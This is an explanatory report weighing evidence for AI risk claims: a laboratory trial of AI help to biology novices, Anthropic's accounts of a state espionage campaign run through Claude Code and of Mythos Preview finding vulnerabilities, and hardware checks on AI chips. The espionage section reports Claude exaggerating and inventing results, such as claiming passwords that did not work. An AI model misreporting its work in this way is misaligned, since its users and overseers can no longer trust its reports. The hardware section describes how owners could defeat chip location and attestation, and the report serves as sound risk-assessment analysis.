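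The AI group completed the core tasks at a slightly lower rate than the internet group (5.2% against 6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. But the result is compatible with a wide range of effects, from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Only nine participants did, too few for a precise comparison.

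The results for individual tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap that chance would produce 2.5% of the time. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the organisers tracked across all the tasks, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

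More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, a much higher share than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had assumed it would be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and the ability to recognise unhealthy cells. The result is probably the trial's best evidence for Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But so few people passed the pipetting task at first that on the second day the organisers relaxed the rules for moving on from it, which suggests that even basic skills take some practice.

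### Why the two results seem to conflict

A model that outperforms virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test ought to be useful to a novice in a virology laboratory, but the test covers only one of the steps involved. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for the model to diagnose, get a correct answer, recognise it as correct, and carry it out. In the test, experts have already noticed and described the problem, and nobody has to carry out the answer.

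The participants' behaviour suggests that several links were weak. Most of the questions in the full test come with an image, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

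*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that, on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes this study and the trial as the most rigorous attempts so far to test the risk empirically. The two results appear at first to support Olvera and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, since AI helped a great deal with computer tasks and much less with laboratory work.

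People who think the barrier is weak can point to more than the age of the models. The participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work, whereas a determined attacker could practise for a year. The rules also forbade them to research or practise the tasks outside their sessions. But an attacker would have to find equipment and materials, work in secret and join the separate tasks together, all of which the trial left out. The trial's success rates could therefore underestimate or overestimate a real attacker's, and it is hard to say which.

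### What the transcripts revealed

The most useful later study of uplift, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), returned to the same trial. Working with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, the researchers compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on molecular cloning. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a way of joining them. This task is done at a computer and requires no manual skill.

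The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the cloning task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
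| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original count found that 21% of those with the right materials succeeded (12 of 56). The new count is limited to those whose plan could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41% (12 of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models partly caused the low uplift, and that models from 2026 avoid several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better.

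If all 60 people who requested materials had received a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the cloning task, twice as many as did. Better models would not have helped the internet group, so a repeat of the trial could well find a large difference between the groups on this task. The estimate of 25 is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan in 2025 may also have been better at lab work. A good plan was also not enough, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable one still failed.

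The finding also helps explain why both camps could cite the trial as support. The strong-barrier camp was right that novices could not recognise bad advice, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued. But that obstacle shrinks as the advice improves, because novices have less need to judge advice that is correct. Better advice would not make up for a lack of hands-on skill in the same way.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the advice is still far from reliable on harder work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could plan complete cloning experiments, and the best one, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. It failed 14 of the 50 planning tasks even with ten attempts at each. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could spot the mistake. This doesn't contradict Rodriguez and colleagues, because the trial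 used a simplified version of cloning. A newer model might remove the obstacle that stopped most people in 2025 and still mislead a novice who attempted a whole project.

Robots may also take over some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA using instructions written by an OpenAI model. Olvera reports that even sceptical biosecurity experts expect general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer, although experts must currently calibrate the robot for each new procedure.

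### Counting the sources

The many documents on the weak-barrier side of this dispute are less independent than they look. SecureBio helped develop the virology test, published the essay against the "myth" of tacit knowledge, and worked on the reanalysis of the trial. RAND published Brent and McKelvey's paper and also took part in the reanalysis, and Nelly Mak co-wrote both the essay and the reanalysis. These overlaps do not make the findings wrong. The count of 29 workable plans comes from notebooks that another team could examine, so it deserves more weight than a general opinion about how hard laboratory work is.

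Claims also change as people repeat them. Chan and colleagues describe what appears to be Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper as a "subsequent analysis" to the trial, and attribute the poliovirus guidance to "current frontier models". But the RAND paper came out two months before the trial's results, and its models dated from 2024. A reader of the review could easily mistake the paper for an expert reply to the trial that used the latest AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, gave part of an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange the heading "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". Listeners who accept that phrase are accepting a much stronger claim than the laboratory evidence supports.

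For now, an assessor would do better to borrow three narrower claims. Novices can learn some basic laboratory skills within weeks, as the trial directly supports. Bad advice held many of them back in 2025 and would probably hold back fewer today. How well they would cope with undocumented problems, or with the later stages of developing a weapon, remains a matter of expert opinion. The first two claims are reasons to expect AI to raise L in Righetti's model, though they don't establish by how much, and the third is a reason to keep a wide range around the estimate of L.

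A repeat of the trial with current models would narrow that range more than another benchmark would. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a study as something for the future. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and reporting results by participants' level of expertise. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far existing measurements are from an estimate of real risk. In October 2026, the University of Virginia School of Data Science announced in *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* that Turner and colleagues at the university would study how closely benchmark scores track what people can do in a laboratory.

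## Withheld evidence in cybersecurity claims

Claims about hacking should be easier to check than claims about biological viruses, because a second specialist can test a reported flaw by running the same program, without spending eight weeks in a laboratory. The usual obstacle is that whoever makes the claim keeps the evidence private. This is often responsible, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

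### Reasons for secrecy

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner doesn't want. An exploit is a working way of using the flaw, and a patch is the repair. Publishing a vulnerability before a patch exists helps attackers as well as readers. As Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, the software industry therefore usually waits 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. For flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter limits of 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest.

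Secrecy about a break-in may last indefinitely, unlike secrecy about a security flaw. An organisation that has lost data to hackers may never want its name published, and investigators who explain how they recognised a group of hackers also show that group what to change to avoid being recognised again.

Specialists accept these reasons but still expect some evidence. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that the best reports on break-ins include indicators of compromise, which are traces of the attack such as the tools the hackers used and the computers they worked from. Other organisations can search their own records for the same traces. This helps them defend themselves and also tests the report, because a company with no stake in it may find the same attackers in its logs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security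 Agency and its foreign counterparts gave detailed indicators in a report on Chinese state espionage, which Murray cites as good practice, so a sensitive subject is not enough to explain leaving them out.

### The espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) contains no indicators of compromise. It describes a group that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. According to the report, Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

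Anthropic inferred the human share of the work, 10–20%, from the speed, number and pattern of the requests the group sent to Claude, but did not explain the calculation or define a unit of work. In the report's two worked examples, Claude works for one to six hours and a human operator for two to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share would be between 1% and 14%, which only partly overlaps with Anthropic's range.

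Both figures leave out the software that the hackers built beforehand to direct Claude. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that building it was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. The percentage could be an accurate summary of Claude's logs and still be a poor guide to how much expertise the attackers needed, which is what a risk assessor wants to know. Klein's estimate that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude is more useful, though equally hard to check.

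Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report on the attacks lacked usable technical detail. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it had no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

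Beaumont and Easterly asked for different evidence. The indicators Beaumont wanted would help to show that the break-ins happened, but would not help much in measuring Claude's share of the work, because only Anthropic's logs record that. The details on Easterly's list would help readers assess the percentage, but publishing them would also come closer to giving other hackers a manual. The claim about Claude's share is therefore both more interesting and harder to support in public.

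In Anthropic's defence, Klein said the company had given indicators privately to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Those organisations could contradict the report if they found it false, though outsiders don't know who they are or whether they checked. The report also includes details that weaken its story. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Murray, though critical, thinks the basic claim is unsurprising because many of the tasks in a break-in resemble the programming that Claude Code does every day. If the claim was already likely, it needs less evidence. Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, as companies usually do when they call their own models dangerous.

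A small correction shows how much readers depended on Anthropic. Its web summary of the report (2025) at first said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A reader who knew the subject might have doubted the first figure, but only people with access to the logs could correct it.

Other publications then introduced errors. CyberScoop reported that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic had said the group targeted about 30 and breached a few. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, lists the case as the "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign" and says Claude performed operations up to and including data theft "at approximately 30 entities". Unless MITRE's staff saw evidence of their own, this official-looking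 entry adds no support to Anthropic's account.

An assessor can reasonably rely on the claim that Claude did much of the routine work in a real espionage operation that succeeded a few times. The assessor should not use the 80–90% figure in a calculation as the share of human skill that AI replaced.

### The claims about Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a much larger claim in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that its new model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's usual defences removed, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic's previous model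 had produced two in several hundred attempts. The company withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

Over 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues described only a few and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. The organisations with access could not supply the missing evidence at first. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was changing its rules to let them share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

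*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, compares the announcement to a highlight reel. Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. According to the essay, this figure doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms before anyone filters its output. If it raises thousands, attackers and defenders still need skilled people to sort through the results.

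### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic could not publish the vulnerabilities, but it used hash commitments to prove that it had written something down.

1. The researchers write a document that describes a flaw or contains an exploit.
2. They run the document through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. Carlini and colleagues used one whose codes are 56 characters long.
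3. They publish the code and keep the document. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the document, provided the document is too detailed to guess.
4. Once users have had time to install the patch, the researchers publish the document.
5. Anybody can run it through the same function. If the result matches the published code, this is the original document. If anyone has changed even a comma, the codes will differ.

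Step 5 works only if it is practically impossible to prepare two documents with the same code. For the function that Carlini and colleagues used, the best general method would take about 5 × 10³³ attempts to find such a pair.

A matching hash proves that the document existed when the hash appeared and has not changed since, so a company cannot announce a discovery in April and write it up in August. But it proves nothing about the contents, and Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Even after they publish a document, the hash cannot show that the flaw is real or severe, or that other tools would have missed it.

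The proof of timing is also only as good as the evidence of when the code appeared. By November 2026 Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 commitments. Their dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An independent copy is better evidence. For example, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the company's totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a public mailing list, the day after they appeared, so any later change to them would be easy to spot.

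Somebody could also commit to many documents and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic's rules partly guard against this. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash from the ledger and marks those it withdraws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones, and therefore doubted Anthropic's rate of valid findings. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the document changes its hash. An outsider cannot tell how many of the 245 were mistakes, since a finding withdrawn before publication shows only its hash and date.

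### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and these are more informative than the hashes. The figures for 2 November 2026 cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Maintainers are the people who look after a piece of software, often as volunteers.

| Stage | Findings | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 | – |
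| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 | 16.8% of those flagged |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review, 3,225 without |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Maintainers released a patch, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

The 94.2% confirmation rate is impressive, and it comes from firms that reproduced each flaw themselves, but it may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. If it does, Claude found almost 36,000 real vulnerabilities. If the firms confirmed only half of the rest, the total would be about 21,800, and if they confirmed a fifth, about 12,300. We can't tell from the published figures which of these totals is closest to the truth.

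The firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic sends them the findings that look most serious first, after the model has checked its own reports and filtered out minor ones. The unreviewed 83% includes every crash and every hypothesis that the models produced, and it would be surprising if the same share of those were real. The 94.2% therefore does not provide the false-alarm rate in the unfiltered output, which was the figure requested in the essay on Schneier's website. Anthropic could estimate that rate cheaply by having the firms review 200 candidates drawn at random. The result would probably be within seven percentage points of the true rate.

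The rate also varies between projects. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of curl, describes a scan of this file-transfer program, which has billions of installations. The report from Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations already described in curl's documentation. One in five is too far below 94.2% to be due to chance, but curl is exceptionally well tested, and Stenberg's team used a stricter standard than the firms, which count a finding as valid even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

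By May, outside reviewers (and occasionally Anthropic itself) had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be valid, but only 62.4% to be both valid and high or critical in severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and projected nearly 3,900 vulnerabilities of that severity. This extrapolation is safer than extending the 94.2% figure because it stays within one class of findings, but it still assumes that the reviewers had not started with the most convincing ones.

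By November, the firms and Claude had given the same severity rating in 88% of 1,868 cases. Most of these were flaws that both rated "high". Claude had rated 302 flaws critical, and the firms upheld that rating for 170 of them, or 56%. The comparison covers only findings on the ledger, and it probably makes Claude's ratings look better than they are because Anthropic prioritizes reporting serious findings. Maintainers tended to rate flaws as less severe than Claude did. Among findings rated by both, Garrity found that Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Maintainers know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they may also prefer to think well of their own software.

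### Why patches are a late sign

A patch is better evidence than a rating, because a maintainer has little reason to repair an imaginary flaw. But patches take time, because someone has to understand the report and then write, test and release the repair, and maintainers are overwhelmed. Stenberg wrote in 2026 that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of the year before, and that he spent almost all his working days on them. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

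Delay explains only part of the low number of patches. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May. In late August, when all of them were more than 90 days old, Garrity found 421 patches claimed on the dashboard. Even if all of those patches came from the reports sent by 22 May, nearly three-quarters of those reports had led to no known patch. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request, so some were probably false alarms. Others may describe real flaws that nobody has had time to fix or that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. The totals don't show how many reports fall into each group, so the low number of patches is only weak evidence against Anthropic's claims.

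The totals also change for reasons unrelated to security. Three fell between October and November, mainly because Anthropic discovered that many reported findings were duplicates. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, could not reconcile the 421 patches with the 202 fixed findings on the ledger. Garrity had noted in an earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication. These problems look more like poor bookkeeping than deception, and an outsider could find them only because Anthropic had published the ledger.

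### Whether other tools would have found the same flaws

Finding a real and severe vulnerability does not necessarily show that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models. Garrity identified 18 vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had probably found those first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence and treats the discovery of flaws separately from the development of exploits.

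To compare models on exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

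The whole interval is above zero, so Mythos Preview was very probably ahead of the trend, though the size of its lead is uncertain. The evidence is not fully independent of Anthropic. Epoch AI names four tests that contributed much of the improvement. Anthropic built one and supported the development of two others, and the fourth belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the supported tests, ExploitBench, has published full records of other models' attempts but only scores for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners use. Anthropic's support doesn't make the scores wrong, and other companies' models were run on the same tests, but outsiders can check those models' results more thoroughly than Mythos Preview's.

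Epoch AI reached no such conclusion about discovery, because every available benchmark was too easy or also tested something else. At 21 major organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people will also find more flaws if they search much harder with an old tool. Mozilla's results with Firefox are ambiguous for the same reason. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether Mozilla put in the same effort both times. Epoch AI thinks the clearest gains in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter. These would save human reviewers a lot of time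 even if the model found nothing that older ones couldn't.

The curl scan comes closest to comparing Mythos with other tools. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 corrections in curl, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos found more advanced flaws than those tools had, and concluded that the excitement was mainly marketing. He added that curl was only one program and that the model might do better on other programs. The order of the scans also matters, because later tools have fewer flaws left to find.

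*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and criticizes Anthropic for refusing to release the details. As one reader commented, someone without the data cannot be sure of the denial either. Settling the question would require giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget to search code that neither had seen, then asking the maintainers to judge the findings without knowing which model had produced them.

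## Hardware guarantees and the conditions attached to them

Chip makers usually state publicly what their protections cover, so outsiders can read the limits of a chip security claim for themselves, which is harder to do with claims about AI hacking. But people outside chip engineering may not realise how much depends on those limits, which tend to get left out as a claim passes from an engineer to a policy researcher and then to a lawmaker.

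### What policy proposals ask of chips

Developers of the leading AI models train them on huge numbers of specialised chips, often more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s or the equivalent, according to O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A handful of companies make these chips, and nobody can copy a chip as they could copy a program. Governments that want to limit or monitor AI development therefore take an interest in the hardware. Most proposals ask for some combination of the following:

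- **Proof of location.** The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. If a chip could prove where it was, the government could tell whether a buyer in a permitted country had passed it on.
- **Reports of use.** A chip could report how much computation it had done, or confirm that a company had run a particular safety test, without revealing the AI model itself.
- **Resistance to tampering.** The chip's owner should not be able to fake the location or the reports.

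*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would require location checks on chips within 180 days. Meanwhile, government departments would study whether to require further features, such as protection against tampering, and those could become mandatory within two years. The location checks would therefore be required before anyone had established that a chip's owner couldn't interfere with them. CSIS notes that the draft bill doesn't explain how the checks would work if somebody had compromised the secure part of the chip.

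### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip holds a private key, a secret number for signing messages. A registry lists the matching public key, which anybody can use to check a signature but not to forge one.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software carries an approved signature, and refuses to run anything else.
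3. A verifier, such as a government agency, sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip computes hashes of its software, combines them with the random number and signs the result.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. Because the random number is new, the owner cannot replay an old answer.

To check a location, servers in several known places send the chip a challenge and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

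distance from the server ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km from the server, and a reply within 10 milliseconds, at most 1,500 km. Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit, and the limit alone may not show which side of a border it is on. The verifier can narrow the area by assuming typical delays, but a chip with an unusually fast private connection would then seem closer to the server than it is.

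The reply shows only where the private key is. If an owner copied the key to a second device in a permitted country, the check would succeed wherever the chip was. The method therefore depends on keeping the key where the owner cannot read it.

A chip's signed report of its use is reliable only if the signing key is secure and the meter is accurate. AI chips already have operation counters, which engineers use to find faults and improve performance, but the user can reset them. A genuine signature shows only that the chip signed the count, which may still be wrong. One chip's report also reveals little about a training run that uses thousands of chips.

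### Secure against whom

Chip makers developed most of these features for cloud computing, where customers process private data on other people's machines. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that isolates a customer's data and programs from other software on the machine, including the cloud company's. A reputable cloud company also has a strong commercial reason not to open up its servers to steal from its customers.

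Under an export ban or a treaty, the chip's owner is the most likely attacker. The owner holds the chip, perhaps for years, and may be a government with its own laboratories. O'Gara and colleagues say that the existing components "are designed with different threat models" and that researchers need to retest them for this purpose.

Academics have defeated hardware protections cheaply. In October 2025, Intel acknowledged in *TEE.fail* that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University had extended an earlier physical attack to newer Intel processors. It thanked them and said their work did not change its "previous out of scope statement for these types of physical attacks".

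To a chip maker, "secure" means secure within a stated threat model. Intel's threat model excludes attacks by somebody with physical access to the hardware, so such an attack can succeed without breaking Intel's promise. A hospital that rents computers from a well-run cloud company may reasonably accept that exclusion, but a treaty inspector could not, because physical attacks are the inspector's main concern.

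The problem extends beyond Intel, whose processors are not the leading AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, explains that the H100 relies on the server's main processor to verify its attestation. It also quotes a 2024 RAND report stating that the H100's own security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

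A claim can lose its conditions even when nobody lies. Suppose an engineer says that a chip can attest to its software as long as nobody physically attacks the chip. A policy researcher writes that current chips support attestation, which could make location checks possible after further work on tampering. A briefing for lawmakers then says that current chips can already support location checks. Each version is a fairly natural summary of the one before, but the last would mislead anyone drafting a law.

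In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could track their users or shut down remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the H20 had any backdoors. American researchers had been proposing to build functions like these into future chips, so a statement about what engineers could add may have been mistaken for a claim about what the chip could already do.

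A Chinese buyer could hardly check Nvidia's denial that its chips contain backdoors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and comparing them with the published design, but this requires the manufacturer to disclose the design. A treaty between rivals would therefore need chips that the maker had not secretly altered and that the owner could not secretly alter.

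### Three sets of feasibility ratings

Lawmakers who cannot assess a chip design may look for a paper that rates the proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is one such paper. It is dated November 2024 but was also posted to a research repository in June 2025, so readers could easily think its ratings are newer than they are. Baker and colleagues followed in July 2025 with an analysis of six "layers" of verification, and Ansari followed in April 2026. The table compares their verdicts on similar mechanisms. The "separate security processor" would sit beside an AI chip, monitor it, and disable it if somebody broke into the enclosure.

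| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a chip by response time | High feasibility, 2–4 years | No separate rating; they would track random samples of chips from factory to disposal | Near-term as software; needs research if it must strongly resist tampering |
| Attesting to a chip's work from a protected area | Medium, 1–4 years | Existing versions are probably hackable | Needs research |
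| Separate security processor | Medium, 2–5 years | Might fit existing chips, but poses technical, logistical and security problems | Needs research |
| Physical inspection | Possible immediately | A useful supplement that could miss hidden sites | Deployable now |

The verdicts look different partly because the papers answer different questions. For Scher and Thiergart, "high" means they know of no major technological obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. They assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

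Baker and colleagues ask whether a method would work against a state determined to hide a violation. Ansari asks how mature the technology is, using a scale based on engineers' readiness levels, and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. Averaging their assessments would make little sense because they answer different questions.

Scher and Thiergart rate location "high", but they note beside the rating that it is unclear whether current chips can protect the private key from physical attack. The rating is reasonable for the timing method, which is fairly simple, but a reader who copies only the rating would miss the uncertainty about the key.

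The time estimates also rest on different assumptions. Ansari uses figures from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, allowing 18 months to four years to develop features built into chips and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The total is five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years for the separate security processor, partly because they expect inspectors to be able to add it to chips already in use. If that proves impractical, their estimate is probably too short, even with unlimited political will.

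### Who made the ratings

None of these ratings comes from a test of the hardware. Scher and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, based their estimates on earlier papers and discussions with experts. The July 2025 paper had five authors, three from RAND and the others from the University of Bristol and an institute for AI verification. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 people from computer security, hardware, machine learning, policy and international relations. Samar Ansari, a computing academic at the University of Chester, wrote the 2026 paper alone. Its ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and Ansari says they do not come from a formal survey of experts.

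The papers are also far from independent. Scher and Thiergart thank Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim, who later wrote much of the RAND paper, and James Petrie, who has designed several of the proposed mechanisms. Baker and colleagues thank Scher and Thiergart. Ansari's reference list includes earlier work by Kulp, Heim, Baker, Scher and Petrie. Agreement among these three papers is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be, although thanking somebody for comments doesn't mean copying their opinion.

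The 18 interviews added some new evidence but also revealed a limit to the experts' knowledge. Many of the computer security experts told Baker and colleagues that these scenarios differed from their usual threat models. Security engineers normally trust somebody, such as the designer or the cloud company, but a treaty has to account for a government that directs all of them to cheat together. Even a leading expert on chip security may therefore have little experience of that problem.

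The RAND paper's strongest criticism is of features built into the chip. Baker and colleagues think these features are unlikely to be robust in current and next-generation chips, and that manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This criticism deserves more weight than general optimism from the same group, because they want verification to succeed and some of their funding comes from donors who want the same.

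### What hardware specialists added

The May 2025 paper by O’Gara and colleagues came out of a workshop in August 2024, and six of its ten authors are hardware-security academics. It gives no feasibility ratings. For each mechanism, it explains the design, describes possible attacks and lists questions that researchers have yet to answer. It also separates several things that people often call "secure":

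- Tamper-proof hardware is impossible to alter with the skills and budget of any relevant attacker.
- Tamper-resistant hardware is too expensive for some of those attackers to alter, but not all of them.
- Tamper-evident hardware can be altered, but an inspector would notice quickly and cheaply.
- Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to interference, for instance by deleting its keys.

Whether a chip is tamper-proof depends on who might attack it, so nobody can tell from the chip alone. Ansari argues that treaties should aim for tamper evidence, which means that interference leaves signs inspectors can look for. A state laboratory could probably alter a few chips but not thousands. Tamper evidence is more realistic than perfect protection, but it only works if the owner lets the inspectors in. Remote checks were attractive partly because they seemed to make inspections unnecessary.

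The specialists also raise practical problems that the ratings barely cover. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small devices, but an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure would have to release a lot of heat. False alarms are another problem. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm per century, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year. If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose about $30 million a year.

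Hardware specialists describe many ways to improve the protections, so their list of open problems does not mean they think the proposals are hopeless. The workshop was meant to produce such a list, and academics have a professional interest in finding that a subject needs more research. The paper is also not fully independent of the others, because Kulp and Petrie helped write it. But a lawmaker can learn from it which conditions remain unmet, which a one-word rating cannot show. Ansari's review does not include the paper in its reference list, so none of the paper's specialist findings reached the review directly.

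### What Nvidia said about smuggling

The need for location checks depends partly on how many chips smugglers are moving, and Nvidia is an obvious source of information about this because of its customers and sales records. In May 2025, according to Bloomberg, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists in Taipei that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. He said that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry it off in a backpack.

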